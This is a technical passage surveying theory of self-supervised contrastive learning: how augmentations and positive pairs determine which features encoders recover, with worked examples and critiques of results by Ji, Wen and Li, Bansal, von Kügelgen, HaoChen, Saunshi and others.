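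Balestriero and LeCun (2022) study wrongly chosen pairs through the graph that links them. They treat the embedding of every training input as freely adjustable and ask how many dimensions the best embeddings fill. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, this number is at most the rank of the graph's matrix, which is roughly the number of separate groups that the pairs form. If the pairs link all photographs taken at the same place, and there are eight places, the embeddings fill about eight dimensions even if the encoder has 32 outputs. The embeddings then contain no useful information for a task that depends on anything other than place.

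VICReg can avoid this. In their calculation with 256 inputs, 32 outputs and a graph of rank 8, a low weight on invariance left the embeddings at full rank, and a high weight collapsed them to the rank of the graph. Over a range of weights in between, the embeddings kept full rank and also contained enough information to solve the task that the graph encoded. They therefore advise lowering the weight when the pairs fit the task badly. For such pairs, they rank VICReg first, then Barlow Twins, then SimCLR.

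The advice about the weight is sound, but the ranking of methods applies to fewer cases than it seems. With ordinary augmentation, every picture is its own group, so the rank of the graph is at least the number of pictures. That is far more than the number of outputs, so the limit has no effect. The limit matters when pairs come from a small number of large groups, such as class labels, places or patients. Full rank doesn't guarantee useful embeddings either. When embeddings are freely adjustable, the loss doesn't determine what the extra dimensions contain, so they could be random numbers. They carry information about the picture only because a real encoder has to compute them from the picture's pixels.

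## What can be proved about recovering the useful features

The alignment thresholds give the conditions under which an encoder trained on noisy data reaches the same solution as one trained on clean data. They are an example of a recovery guarantee, which assumes a model of how hidden "true" features produce the inputs and then bounds the gap between those features and the ones an encoder learns.

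Training can mix an encoder's outputs freely, so the linear results compare subspaces instead of individual outputs. Let the columns of U* be an orthonormal basis for the span of the k true features, let those of U be one for the span of the learned features, and let those of U⊥ be one for the orthogonal complement of U's span. The sine distance is ‖U⊥ᵀU*‖. For a single feature, it is the sine of the angle between the true and learned directions, and for k features it is at most √k. Results for nonlinear encoders instead require an invertible function between the learned and true features.

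### Features spread over many pixels

Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, compare contrastive learning with autoencoders on data of the form

x = U*z + ξ,

where the k entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance ν². The noise ξ is uncorrelated between pixels, with variance σᵢ² in pixel i. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model. The covariance of the inputs is ν²U*U*ᵀ + D, where D is the diagonal matrix of noise variances.

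For each pixel, the augmentation chooses one of the two views with equal probability, keeps the pixel in that view and sets it to zero in the other. The covariance between pixel i of the first view and pixel j of the second is then a quarter of the original covariance if i and j differ, and zero if they are the same pixel. The noise contributes only to the diagonal of the original covariance, so it does not appear in the cross-covariance between the views, which equals ν²/4 times U*U*ᵀ with its diagonal set to zero.

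Two independent masks would not have this effect. A given pixel would appear in both views a quarter of the time, and the covariance between views would be a quarter of the full input covariance, including the noise.

The loss is the average dot product of unrelated views minus that of positive pairs, plus a penalty on ‖WWᵀ‖² that discourages duplicate outputs. The linear encoder that minimizes this loss keeps the top k eigenvectors of the covariance between views. Like encoders near W = 0, it therefore ranks directions by this covariance rather than by r. A linear autoencoder, by contrast, performs PCA on the full covariance, which includes D.

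Suppose shape has variance 4 and affects 100 pixels equally, and the noise has variance 9 in one pixel and 1 in the others. The first principal component then lies almost entirely on the noisy pixel, at a sine distance of 0.98 from shape. With unlimited data, the contrastive encoder recovers shape exactly.

For d pixels and n inputs, with n > d and d much larger than k, the two bounds on the expected sine distance are

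contrastive: at most C · [k^(3/2) log d / d + √(dk/n)],

autoencoder: at least c√k,

where C and c are constants. The first contrastive term is a bias, because removing the diagonal also removes a little of the features. More data doesn't reduce it, but more pixels do. The second term is sampling error. For 3,072 pixels, 10 features and 50,000 pictures, the terms are 0.08 and 0.78 with C set to 1, compared with a maximum distance of 3.16. According to a result cited in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), no method can improve on the sampling term by more than a constant factor when the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed.

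The contrastive bound assumes incoherence, meaning that every feature is spread over many pixels. A feature confined to a single pixel disappears along with the noise from the covariance between views.

The autoencoder bound depends on strong noise that is clearly stronger in some pixels than in others. Ji and colleagues describe this unevenness as a technical condition that makes the autoencoder's solution unique, but it also affects whether PCA can recover U*. If the noise variance is the same in every pixel, D raises all the eigenvalues equally, and PCA recovers U* given enough data.

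They also prove that the autoencoder still fails to recover the useful features when its inputs are masked, but their autoencoder reconstructs each masked view from itself, which doubles the covariance's diagonal relative to the other entries. A model that predicts the hidden pixels from the visible ones relies on the same noise-free covariance as the contrastive encoder, which is why *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* could prove recovery for masked prediction. Their result therefore supports training on pairs that share no pixels more than it supports contrastive losses.

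Ji and colleagues give grass and sky as examples of noise, but these don't fit their model well. Grass makes many pixels vary together, so it survives the masks just as an object does.

### Rare features in dense noise

*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) uses the same complementary masks with a nonlinear encoder. Its inputs are x = Fz + ξ, where each of the p entries of z is −1, 0 or 1, and nearly all are 0. The columns of F are perpendicular, and each spreads over many pixels. The noise ξ has the same variance in every direction, and there are far more pixels than features.

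With p = 1,000 and the unspecified constants set to 1, each feature is active in about 2 out of 1,000 pictures. Its variance is 0.0019, less than the noise variance of 0.0026, so even a linear encoder that finds the right directions outputs more noise than signal. But an active feature has size 1, about 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. A neuron that outputs zero unless |wᵀx| exceeds a threshold can therefore pass the feature and block nearly all the noise. The encoder is one layer of such neurons, each made of two ReLUs.

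Wen and Li prove that without augmentation, the network's output for a picture points in almost exactly the same direction as its output for that picture's noise alone. A linear probe then fails however many labels it has. (The paper's bound on classification accuracy tends to zero, which can't be right, since reversing the predictions would make them almost perfect.) Without augmentation, the two views are identical, so r is 1 in every direction and matching favours none of them. The noise dominates because it fills so many more directions than the useful features, and differs so much between pictures, that it is the easiest way to tell them apart.

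Masking makes the noise in the two views independent, so early in training, pulling the views together no longer strengthens the noise directions, and the weights along each feature grow at a rate proportional to that feature's variance. Later, each neuron specialises in a few features, and every feature has at least one neuron dedicated to it. A probe then needs only slightly more than p labelled examples. Wen and Li call this principle feature decoupling.

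Unlike the other four results, the theorem covers the training process itself. But the proof assumes the neurons' thresholds are raised by hand on a set schedule, and the guarantee holds only for a certain range of training steps.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree qualitatively with this account. Networks trained with cropping alone learned dense mixtures of colours. Adding colour distortion removed some of these mixtures, left clearer edges and shapes, and made the neurons fire more sparsely. However, a dense feature can still be useful, as colour is for telling flowers apart.

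### Pairs drawn from the same class

Masks remove only noise that is uncorrelated between pixels. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models* (Bansal, Kavis and Sanghavi, 2024) allows noise with any covariance but assumes much more informative pairs. The data come from K Gaussian classes with different means μ₁, …, μ_K and the same covariance. With probability δ, a positive pair consists of two independent draws from the same class. Otherwise, the two draws come from the whole mixture.

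When δ = 1 and the overall mean is zero, B and A are the between-class and within-class covariances of linear discriminant analysis. The goal is to recover the Fisher subspace, the span of A⁻¹μ₁, …, A⁻¹μ_K, which that method finds from labels. Projecting an input onto this subspace leaves the probability of each class unchanged, so a classifier can be as accurate on the projection as on the full input.

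PCA can miss the Fisher subspace completely. Suppose two equally common classes have means at −1 and 1 on the horizontal axis, and the variance within each class is 0.1 horizontally and 9 vertically. PCA keeps the vertical direction because the total variance is 9 vertically and only 1.1 horizontally, and the two classes merge. The view correlation is 0.91 horizontally and 0 vertically. If each class had the same variance in every direction, PCA would find the Fisher subspace.

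Bansal and colleagues prove that a linear encoder with at least K outputs, trained on InfoNCE with unnormalised embeddings, uses only directions in the Fisher subspace, and uses all of them when δ = 1. It uses no other directions because, once the data are rescaled so that A is the identity, a weight outside the span of the class means adds noise to the comparisons with unrelated inputs without helping to match pairs.

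They conjecture that the encoder also uses the whole subspace when δ is below 1, and their simulations support this. The covariance account gives a reason to expect it. False pairs change the covariance between views from B to δB and leave T unchanged, so every r shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

The theorem includes a similar claim for a simplified SimSiam with no predictor or stop-gradient, a penalty ξ on the squared length of the embeddings, and a limit on the size of W. This claim is wrong as printed because the limit on W depends on the units of the data. For class means ±(1, 1), within-class variances 1 and 4, δ = 1 and ξ = 0.1, the best encoder measures the direction (1, 0.85), whereas the Fisher direction is (1, 0.25). The claim holds if the limit applies after rescaling A to the identity. Their condition on ξ then amounts to ξ < δr for every direction that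 separates the classes. The mistake may partly explain why SimSiam did worse than InfoNCE in their tests. They attribute the worse results to difficult optimisation.

In one test, ResNet-50 features of pictures from 20 ImageNet classes were reduced to ten dimensions by four different methods and then clustered. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, InfoNCE scored 0.98, linear discriminant analysis 0.84, SimSiam 0.70 and PCA 0.59. InfoNCE can do better than discriminant analysis because it also adjusts the variance of each direction, which matters when clustering by distance.

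However, each positive pair in this test was two pictures with the same class label. The result is good evidence that pairs can replace labels, but not that augmentation produces such pairs. Two crops of one photograph of a dog share the same dog and the same lawn behind it as well as the class, so the variance within a class is much larger than the variance that cropping creates.

### Noise at right angles to the signal

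*A Probabilistic Model for Non-Contrastive Learning* models inputs as x = Uz + noise, where U contains the signal directions and the entries of z have variance 1. The covariance of the augmentation noise is A. The method chooses the U that makes the observed pairs most probable.

The log-probability of a pair is the sum of a term for the input and a term for the difference between the input and its view. When both kinds of noise are equal in all directions, the second term doesn't contain U, which is why the result is PCA. The second term also doesn't contain U for any other A that doesn't depend on U, so an uneven augmentation helps recover U only if the model also specifies how the unevenness relates to the signal.

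The paper's other case does so, with

data noise: ρI − UUᵀ, augmentation noise: A = γI − UUᵀ,

where ρ and γ are greater than 1. Along the signal, the data noise has variance ρ − 1 and the signal itself adds 1. In every other direction, the noise has variance ρ. The total is ρ everywhere, so PCA has no way to find the signal. The augmentation variance is γ − 1 along the signal and γ elsewhere. The most probable U therefore consists of the directions in which the views differ least, which is also the solution of the plain matching loss with perpendicular weights of length 1. As γ approaches 1, the augmentation leaves the signal alone and moves inputs only at right angles to it.

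This fits the ranking by r, since b is the same in every direction and the smallest a gives the highest r. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because it defines the signal as the part that the augmentation disturbs least. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is strong and leaves open which features, if any, satisfy it under cropping or blurring. It also notes that adding equal noise to all pixels often helps in practice, which it attributes to the noise becoming unequal after a nonlinear transformation.

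### Variables that augmentation leaves unchanged

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), assumes neither linearity nor Gaussian noise. A smooth invertible function generates each picture from hidden variables, which are divided into content c and style s. Style may depend on content, as when snow hares have white fur. An augmentation leaves c exactly as it was and changes a random subset of the style variables. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and when it changes it must be able to take any nearby value.

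The main theorem concerns an encoder g with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the augmented picture. H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs fill the cube evenly. The theorem states that g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the outputs contain all the information about content and depend on nothing else.

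The proof first constructs a function of content alone whose output is uniformly distributed over the cube, which shows that a perfect match and maximal entropy are possible together. Every minimiser must therefore achieve both. A minimiser cannot depend on style anywhere, because some change of style would then alter its output and break the match. It also cannot merge different contents, because a result from earlier work shows that its output would then not be uniform.

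InfoNCE approximates this loss when there are many negatives, but the theorem requires unlimited data and a global minimum. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* points out a weakness of closely related theorems about pairs of measurements: on a finite sample, a flexible enough encoder can minimize the loss by numbering the training examples.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, a nonlinear regression on the encoder's outputs explained 98–100% of the variance in content. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. Style can therefore still be predicted from the outputs of an encoder that isolates content, if style depends on content.

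Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered pictures of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. When they changed the positions directly in the renderer, a linear probe identified the object perfectly. When they used small crops instead, the probe's accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing, but the outputs predicted the background colour perfectly. Adding colour distortion to the crops raised the accuracy to 1.00. They conclude that crops with colour distortion isolate the object class, but the outputs also explained 93% of the variance in the spotlight's position.

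Crops break the assumptions by changing several variables together and producing pictures that the renderer could not. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, object more generally that strong cropping changes every variable to some degree, and they generalise InfoNCE to recover hidden variables in that setting. In the four-direction example, a is above zero in every direction, so strictly speaking there is no content. The theorem has no counterpart to r, so it cannot rank a slightly disturbed direction above a heavily disturbed one.

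The theorem also leaves the content variables mixed together. An encoder may output the sum and difference of an object's horizontal and vertical positions instead of the positions. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows how augmentation can separate them. Each picture gets its own recorded augmentation strength, and each variable's variance changes differently with that strength. For instance, the horizontal position might have variance e^q and the vertical e^(2q) at strength q. Their sum and difference are then correlated at every strength except q = 0, which rules out that mixture. The proof assumes Gaussian variation, and the augmentations in the image experiments targeted known variables.

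### The limit these results share

The five results make quite different assumptions about the data:

| Result | Data | Difference between views | What the encoder recovers | Assumption that does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Linear features, uneven pixel noise | No pixel in common | The feature subspace, approximately | Features spread over many pixels, and noise does not |
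| Wen and Li | Rare features, dense noise | No pixel in common | Individual features | The same, plus thresholds that rise during training |
| Bansal and colleagues | Gaussian classes with equal covariance | Everything except the class | The subspace that best separates the classes | Pairs are fresh draws from one class |
| *A Probabilistic Model for Non-Contrastive Learning* | Linear signal hidden from PCA | Mostly non-signal directions | The signal subspace | Augmentation disturbs the signal least |
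| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth invertible function of content and style | Style only | Content, up to an invertible function | Content never changes, and all style can |

In every case, the augmentation or the choice of pairs determines what counts as a feature. Two people might use the same pictures and augmentations, one to recognise objects and the other to recognise landscapes. Their training data are identical, so any method gives them the same encoder, even though the background that the second person needs is a nuisance to the first. Any theorem about recovering the useful features from unlabelled pairs must therefore assume that the augmentation fits the task.

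A nuisance that the augmentation doesn't vary therefore counts as content. If all crops of a photograph share its background, the background belongs to c in von Kügelgen and colleagues' model and to U* in Ji and colleagues' model. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar condition for linear Gaussian data collected in several environments. To separate the stable directions from the spurious ones, the environments generally have to differ in ways that expose every spurious direction. Even if most nuisances vary, the encoder can still keep the ones that don't.

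The opposite error is to vary something useful, which then counts as style. Colour jitter does this to the colour of flowers. Pairing pictures by class treats every difference within a class as style, and experiments cited by Ji and colleagues suggest that this can lower accuracy on other datasets. Compared with pairing augmented copies, it raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7–8% but lowered it by 5.5% on SUN397, a collection of scenes. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, can also lose useful features. Bansal and colleagues prove that a linear version keeps only directions that separate the classes, but it can miss some of them, such as a visible difference that the captions don't reflect.

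Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular caution in medical imaging for this reason. They add that discarding style isn't always desirable, even when content and style are split correctly, because style may correlate with the answer and improve predictions while that correlation holds.

One response is to keep both the invariant and the varying variables, in separate blocks of the output. *SplitJEPA* (2026) proves that predicting embeddings while requiring consistency in one block can recover both in this form if the variation is rich enough. A user could then take colour from the varying block to classify flowers and ignore it when recognising objects. Shape would still share a block with the background unless the background also varied between views.

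## What changes when the encoder is nonlinear

A linear encoder chooses among directions of the data. A deep network can also output the square of a direction, the product of two directions, or a number that is 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else. The view correlation extends to any such function. If f has mean zero over all views, and v and v′ are a positive pair, then

r(f) = E[f(v)f(v′)] / E[f(v)²],

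which is b/t when f is a weighted sum of pixels. The split of the total covariance holds for the embeddings of any encoder, so the argument for a fixed covariance still works: among encoders whose k outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the one that places views closest together outputs the k functions with the highest r. But there are far more functions than directions, and many of them can tie for first place.

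### The augmentation graph

The spectral contrastive loss of HaoChen and colleagues is based on a graph whose nodes are all possible views of all possible inputs, including inputs outside the training set. The link between views v and v′ has weight w(v, v′), the probability of getting that pair by drawing a random input and augmenting it twice. Two inputs are connected if they can produce the same view.

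Let w(v) be the total weight of the links at v. The normalised adjacency matrix has entries w(v, v′)/√(w(v)w(v′)). Dividing each entry of its top eigenvectors by √w(v) gives the functions with the highest view correlations. Its eigenvalues are the values of r.

This is the linear theory applied to a very long input. If we replace each view with a list of zeros and a single 1 in a position reserved for that view, any function of the view is a weighted sum of the list's entries. T becomes the diagonal matrix of the w(v), B becomes the matrix of the w(v, v′), and R = T^(−1/2)BT^(−1/2) is the normalised adjacency matrix. Because this version doesn't subtract the mean, the constant function comes first, with r = 1. Under the spectral contrastive loss, each kept function has variance r, as in the linear case.

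Take two pictures of dogs and two of cats, with one typical view each. Suppose augmentation turns a picture into its own typical view with probability 0.6, into that of the other picture of the same animal with probability 0.3, and into each of the remaining two with probability 0.05. The matrix R is then

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Cat 1 | Cat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
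| Dog 2 | 0.365 | 0.455 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cat 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.455 | 0.365 |
| Cat 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.365 | 0.455 |

For example, the entry for the two dogs is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.365, with one term for each picture that could have produced the pair.

The constant function has r = 1. The function that is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats has r = 0.455 + 0.365 − 0.18 = 0.64. The two functions that separate pictures of the same animal have r = 0.09. An encoder with two outputs therefore keeps the constant function and the dog–cat function, with a loss of −1 − 0.64² = −1.41. If it grouped dog 1 with cat 1 instead, the loss would be −1.01.

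HaoChen and colleagues prove that such an encoder supports an accurate linear probe under three conditions. Views must rarely be ambiguous between classes. The graph must not contain too many separate clusters, and the encoder must have more than two outputs for each cluster. The network must be able to represent a minimiser of the loss. The probe's error is then at most α/ρ², up to constants and logarithms, where α is the chance of misjudging the class from a view (0.1 in the example). With m clusters, ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into m + 1 pieces. In the example, separating dogs from cats cuts 18% of each group's link weight, but with any division into three pieces, at least one piece has at least 55% of its link weight cut.

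The ranking by r still holds, but its usefulness now depends on how the pictures within each class are connected. HaoChen and colleagues argue that pictures of two very different French bulldogs are connected through a chain of other bulldog pictures, each similar enough to the next to share a view. Most of the chain may be missing from the training set. Two training pictures almost never share a view, so the graph of the training set alone has almost no edges. Pictures can also be connected by the wrong feature, such as background. A small crop that shows only grass could come from a picture of a dog or a cow, so it links the two.

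### Nonlinear functions compete for outputs

A nonlinear encoder can fill several outputs with different functions of the same direction. If the four directions of the running example are independent and Gaussian, a classical result on Hermite polynomials gives every r. The Hermite polynomial of degree i in background has r = 0.9^i, and multiplying it by the one of degree j in shape gives a feature with r = 0.9^i × 0.8^j. The ranking begins with background (0.9), a quadratic in background (0.81), shape (0.8), a cubic in background (0.73) and background times shape (0.72).

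Eight functions that depend only on background and shape come before fine detail, which is at 0.6. Not counting the constant, a nonlinear encoder therefore needs nine outputs to include fine detail, while a linear one needs three. The four directions keep their order, but the most stable ones now take up several outputs each.

When data form clusters, a nonlinear function can be more stable than any linear one. Suppose there are two kinds of background, at −3 and 3, and augmentation adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. The position along the background direction still has r = 0.9, but its sign has r = 0.995. For two kinds of shape at −2 and 2, taking the sign raises r from 0.8 to 0.91.

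### When pictures share no views

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, object that real augmentations seldom connect different pictures. If every picture in the small graph produces only its own typical view, R is the identity and every function has r = 1. Grouping dog 1 with cat 1 then gives a loss of −2, the same as grouping the dogs together.

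They prove a general version. Suppose that no two inputs share a view, that the classes are balanced, and that the encoder has few outputs compared with the number of possible inputs. Then for any encoder, there is another with an equal or lower contrastive loss on which a linear probe does little better than guessing. The proof shuffles embeddings between inputs, so a dog may get a cat's embedding. This doesn't change the loss, because the loss rewards separating individual inputs. With 128 outputs, a million inputs and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, the probe's error is at least 46%. In this setting, the augmentations and the value of the loss are therefore not enough to guarantee that a linear probe will do well.

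Their simplest example uses inputs that are lists of 1s and −1s, with the class determined by the first few entries. Augmentation multiplies all the other entries by one random number between 0 and 1. For those entries b = 1/4 and t = 1/3, so r = 0.75, while the informative entries have r = 1. A linear encoder therefore keeps the informative entries. But multiplying by a positive number doesn't change an entry's sign, so the sign of every entry has r = 1, and the objective no longer favors the informative entries when the encoder is nonlinear.

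| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, informative | 4.939 | 100% |
| Unrestricted, uninformative | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss has the most accurate probe. Saunshi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about encoders that are linear in some fixed list of features. The eigenvalues in the theorem are the values of 1 − r for those features. With k informative entries and a class that depends on one of them, the probe's error is at most 32k times the encoder's excess loss, where 32 = 2/(1 − 0.75)². The linear conclusion still holds here because the features can express the class but not the signs of the shrunken entries.

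To test how close real augmentations come to this situation, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of the same class a view came from. The network was right on more than 99.5% of new views. Another of their results implies that, at an error of 0.5%, the best function a 128-output encoder has to leave out still has an r of about 0.99, so the loss barely distinguishes it from the functions the encoder keeps.

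This doesn't fully answer HaoChen and colleagues, whose graph includes every possible picture. A classifier can easily tell 5,000 dogs apart even if unseen dogs would connect them in that graph. Saunshi and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to each picture that identified it in every view, so different pictures never shared a view. Like the watermark mentioned earlier, these pixels act as a nuisance with r = 1. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network without convolutions or attention) used them to reach a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their probes performed close to chance. The ResNet didn't use the pixels, and its probe did well even though its loss was far from the minimum.

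With SimCLR's ordinary augmentations, the three architectures performed similarly, but the differences grew when cropping was removed. Saunshi and colleagues also found encoders with low loss but poor probe performance under the ordinary augmentations when they changed the training procedure adversarially. The similar results therefore do not show that architecture matters little under good augmentations. On news articles, a simple model that ignores word order reached about 90% accuracy under four kinds of augmentation, while a transformer or a recurrent network did badly under some of them despite a low loss.

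HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, include the architecture in the theory. They show that a model of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and leaves out many others. The encoder can then have far fewer outputs than there are clusters, which the original theorem did not allow. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about recovering hidden variables. When the positive pairs aren't diverse enough, the contrastive loss does not determine the geometry of those variables, and in the experiments more data helped only when the architecture restricted the solutions.

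### Kernels as a model of architecture

Kernel theory lets us calculate the role of the architecture. As in the kernel version of stepwise learning, the encoder is linear in a fixed list of features, so the linear results apply with A, B and T as covariances of those features. The theory also assumes that the features don't change during training. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (Libo Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) cites a proof that this approximation is valid for Barlow Twins in wide networks.

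The approach has roots in supervised learning. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) approximates the effect of augmentation on a kernel classifier by averaging the features over views and adding a penalty on their variance. The averaged features correspond to the centres that make up B, and the variance penalty corresponds to A.

Kiani, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Self-Supervised Learning in the Kernel Regime*, solved the self-supervised problem for a single batch of training views. Let G be a table with a 1 for each positive pair and 0 elsewhere. For a new input x, let c(x) be the list of coefficients that best reproduces its features as a weighted sum of the training views' features. With at least as many outputs as training views, a variant of the spectral contrastive loss gives the embeddings of x and x′ the dot product

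c(x)ᵀ(I + G)c(x′).

For two training views, this value is 1 if they form a pair and 0 if they don't. A new picture whose features closely resemble those of one training view gets nearly the same embedding as that view. The augmentations set the relations among the training views, and the kernel extends those relations to new pictures.

With fewer outputs, the encoder keeps the top eigenvectors of I + G. But every positive pair contributes an eigenvalue of 2, so when there are more pairs than outputs, the formula doesn't determine which eigenvectors to keep. Saunshi and colleagues described this tie. Kiani and colleagues also ask for the smallest possible weights, which can break the tie.

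Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023), in *The SSL Interplay*, worked out how a preference for small weights changes the ranking. They added a penalty on the squared size of the weights to squared VICReg. Let h be the squared size of the weights needed to represent a function at variance 1, which measures the function's complexity for that architecture. If the augmentation and the architecture have the same eigenfunctions, the variance of a function in the embedding is

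s = max(0, 1 − c(1 − r) − λh),

where c is the weight of invariance and 2λ is the weight of the penalty. (The paper omits the factor of 2, which only changes the scale of λ.) With λ = 0 this is exactly the linear formula. With c = 0 the augmentations drop out and the encoder performs kernel PCA.

At c = 1 the score is r − λh. Cabannes and colleagues illustrate it with three functions whose (r, h) values are (0.9, 0.4), (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.125). An encoder with one output keeps the most stable function when λ is below 1, the middle one when λ is between 1 and 2, and the simplest when λ is above 2.

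A penalty of this kind can break the tie between the unconnected pictures. Suppose the kernel assigns a similarity of 1 between a picture and itself, 0.5 between pictures of the same animal and 0.1 between pictures of different animals. Then h is 2.35 for the constant function, 3.08 for the function that separates dogs from cats, and 8 for functions that split the dogs or the cats. With λ = 0.1, their scores are 0.76, 0.69 and 0.2, so an encoder with two outputs groups the pictures by animal. The architecture has supplied information that the augmentations lack, but it can also supply the wrong information. If the kernel assigns a higher similarity to pictures taken on grass than to pictures of dogs, the same calculation groups the pictures by grass.

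The penalty also helps with the polynomials in the Gaussian example. If a function's complexity equals its degree, any λ above 0.21 moves fine detail back to third place, ahead of the quadratic in background. Colour disappears when λ exceeds 0.25.

Cabannes and colleagues apply the theory to cropping, which the linear model handled badly. Their inputs are again lists of 1s and −1s, and the basic functions are products of some entries. Suppose a crop keeps a window of 16 neighbouring entries out of 32 arranged in a ring, and replaces the rest with random values. The r of a product is the squared probability that the window covers all its entries. It is 0.22 for two neighbours, 0.06 for two entries eight places apart, and zero for entries too far apart to fit in the window. Cropping therefore favours local features. A linear encoder cannot benefit from this, because single entries all have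 r = 0.25. A fully connected network also favours products of few entries, and a convolutional one can further favour products of nearby entries.

The best balance depends on the task. In a simulation on a sphere, a small penalty was better for learning a cubic function that the augmentation left unchanged, and a larger one was better for a linear function that the augmentation changed. Some penalty is always necessary with finite data. Without it, each training picture is its own cluster, and the encoder can fit noise by treating the pictures as unrelated. Cabannes and colleagues suggest stronger augmentation, a simpler architecture or earlier stopping as remedies.

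They also bound the error from training on n pictures with m views each. One part of the bound depends on σ²/n, where σ² measures variation between pictures, and another depends on the variation between views divided by nm. If the total number of views nm is fixed, using more pictures shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so it is generally better to use many pictures with two views each than fewer pictures with more views each.

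### A guarantee without the architecture

In *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023) give bounds that hold for any encoder, and dispute the claim that guarantees must depend on the architecture. They assume that augmentation barely changes the function to be learned, meaning that this function is the average, over an input's views, of a function with r close to 1.

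The bounds depend on two numbers. One is the augmentation complexity κ, which measures how distinctive the views of one input are. If p(v|x) is the probability that input x produces view v, and p(v) is the overall probability of v, then κ² is the largest value over all inputs of

Σᵥ p(v|x)²/p(v).

It is 1 if all inputs produce the same views. In the graph of dogs and cats, it is 1.82, which is also the sum of the four values of r. If no views are shared, it is 4, the number of pictures.

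The other number, the trace gap, measures the encoder's quality. Zhai and colleagues compute the sum of the view correlations that the encoder keeps, which equals Tr(Q⁻¹F), where Q is the covariance of the outputs over all views and F is the covariance of their averages for each input. They note that linear discriminant analysis also uses this sum. The trace gap compares the sum with the highest that an encoder with one more output could reach. In the connected graph, the gap is 0.09 for an encoder that outputs the constant and the animal, and 0.64 for one that groups dog 1 with cat 1.

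Without shared views, the gap is 1 for both encoders and κ² grows with the number of possible pictures, so the guarantee becomes empty. This must happen if the result of Saunshi and colleagues is correct, so the two papers are compatible. A theory can leave out the architecture if the augmentations connect enough pictures, and the disagreement is about whether real augmentations do.

The complexity κ is still useful for comparing augmentations. Zhai and colleagues found in experiments that stronger masking lowered κ and narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Masking that was too strong made training performance poor, and test performance was best at an intermediate strength.

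### Designing augmentations for a chosen representation

Given a set of inputs, a kernel and a desired representation, Libo Feigin and colleagues construct augmentations that make training produce that representation, up to an invertible linear map and a shift. They prove this works for VICReg, the spectral contrastive loss and Barlow Twins if the kernel can distinguish all the inputs and the desired outputs aren't redundant.

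For the first two losses, the construction needs only two alterations, each applied with probability one half. One leaves the input's features unchanged. The other projects them onto the subspace that the desired representation uses, which removes everything else.

In the covariance account, this works because every direction inside the chosen subspace ranks above every direction outside it, whatever their variances. Inside the subspace the views never differ, so r = 1. Outside it, a and b are equal, so r = 1/2, as for colour when augmentation turns half of the views grey. In the four-direction example, an encoder with two outputs would keep shape and fine detail if augmentation removed both background and colour from half of the views.

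With a nonlinear kernel, the projection happens in feature space, and the projected features may not correspond to any image. Libo Feigin and colleagues therefore search for an input whose features are close to the projected ones. The resulting images need not resemble the data, and they can differ noticeably between two architectures even when the desired representation is the same. This contradicts the common idea that good augmentations must be varied and realistic. In support, Feigin and colleagues cite experiments in which cropping alone gave state-of-the-art results with enough data.

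The result extends the conclusion from the linear theory that whoever designs the augmentations controls which features the encoder keeps. But it doesn't help find useful features, because the construction requires having the desired representation in advance, for instance from an already trained network.

### Small alterations and the Jacobian

If alterations are small, a linear approximation describes any smooth encoder without fixing its features. Let a view be v = x + e, where e has mean zero and covariance A, and let J be the encoder's Jacobian at x, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input value. Then

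f(v) ≈ f(x) + Je,

and the covariance of the embeddings of one input's views is approximately JAJᵀ. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, use this formula to study how different losses shape an encoder. For a linear encoder J = W, which gives back WAWᵀ.

The matching term becomes 2 Tr(JAJᵀ), averaged over inputs, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. If A is the same in every direction, the term penalises the encoder's squared slope, mainly where inputs are common. Cabannes and colleagues point out that the encoder should then change little inside a dense cluster and more in the empty space between clusters. A linear encoder can't vary its slope in this way because its slope is the same everywhere.

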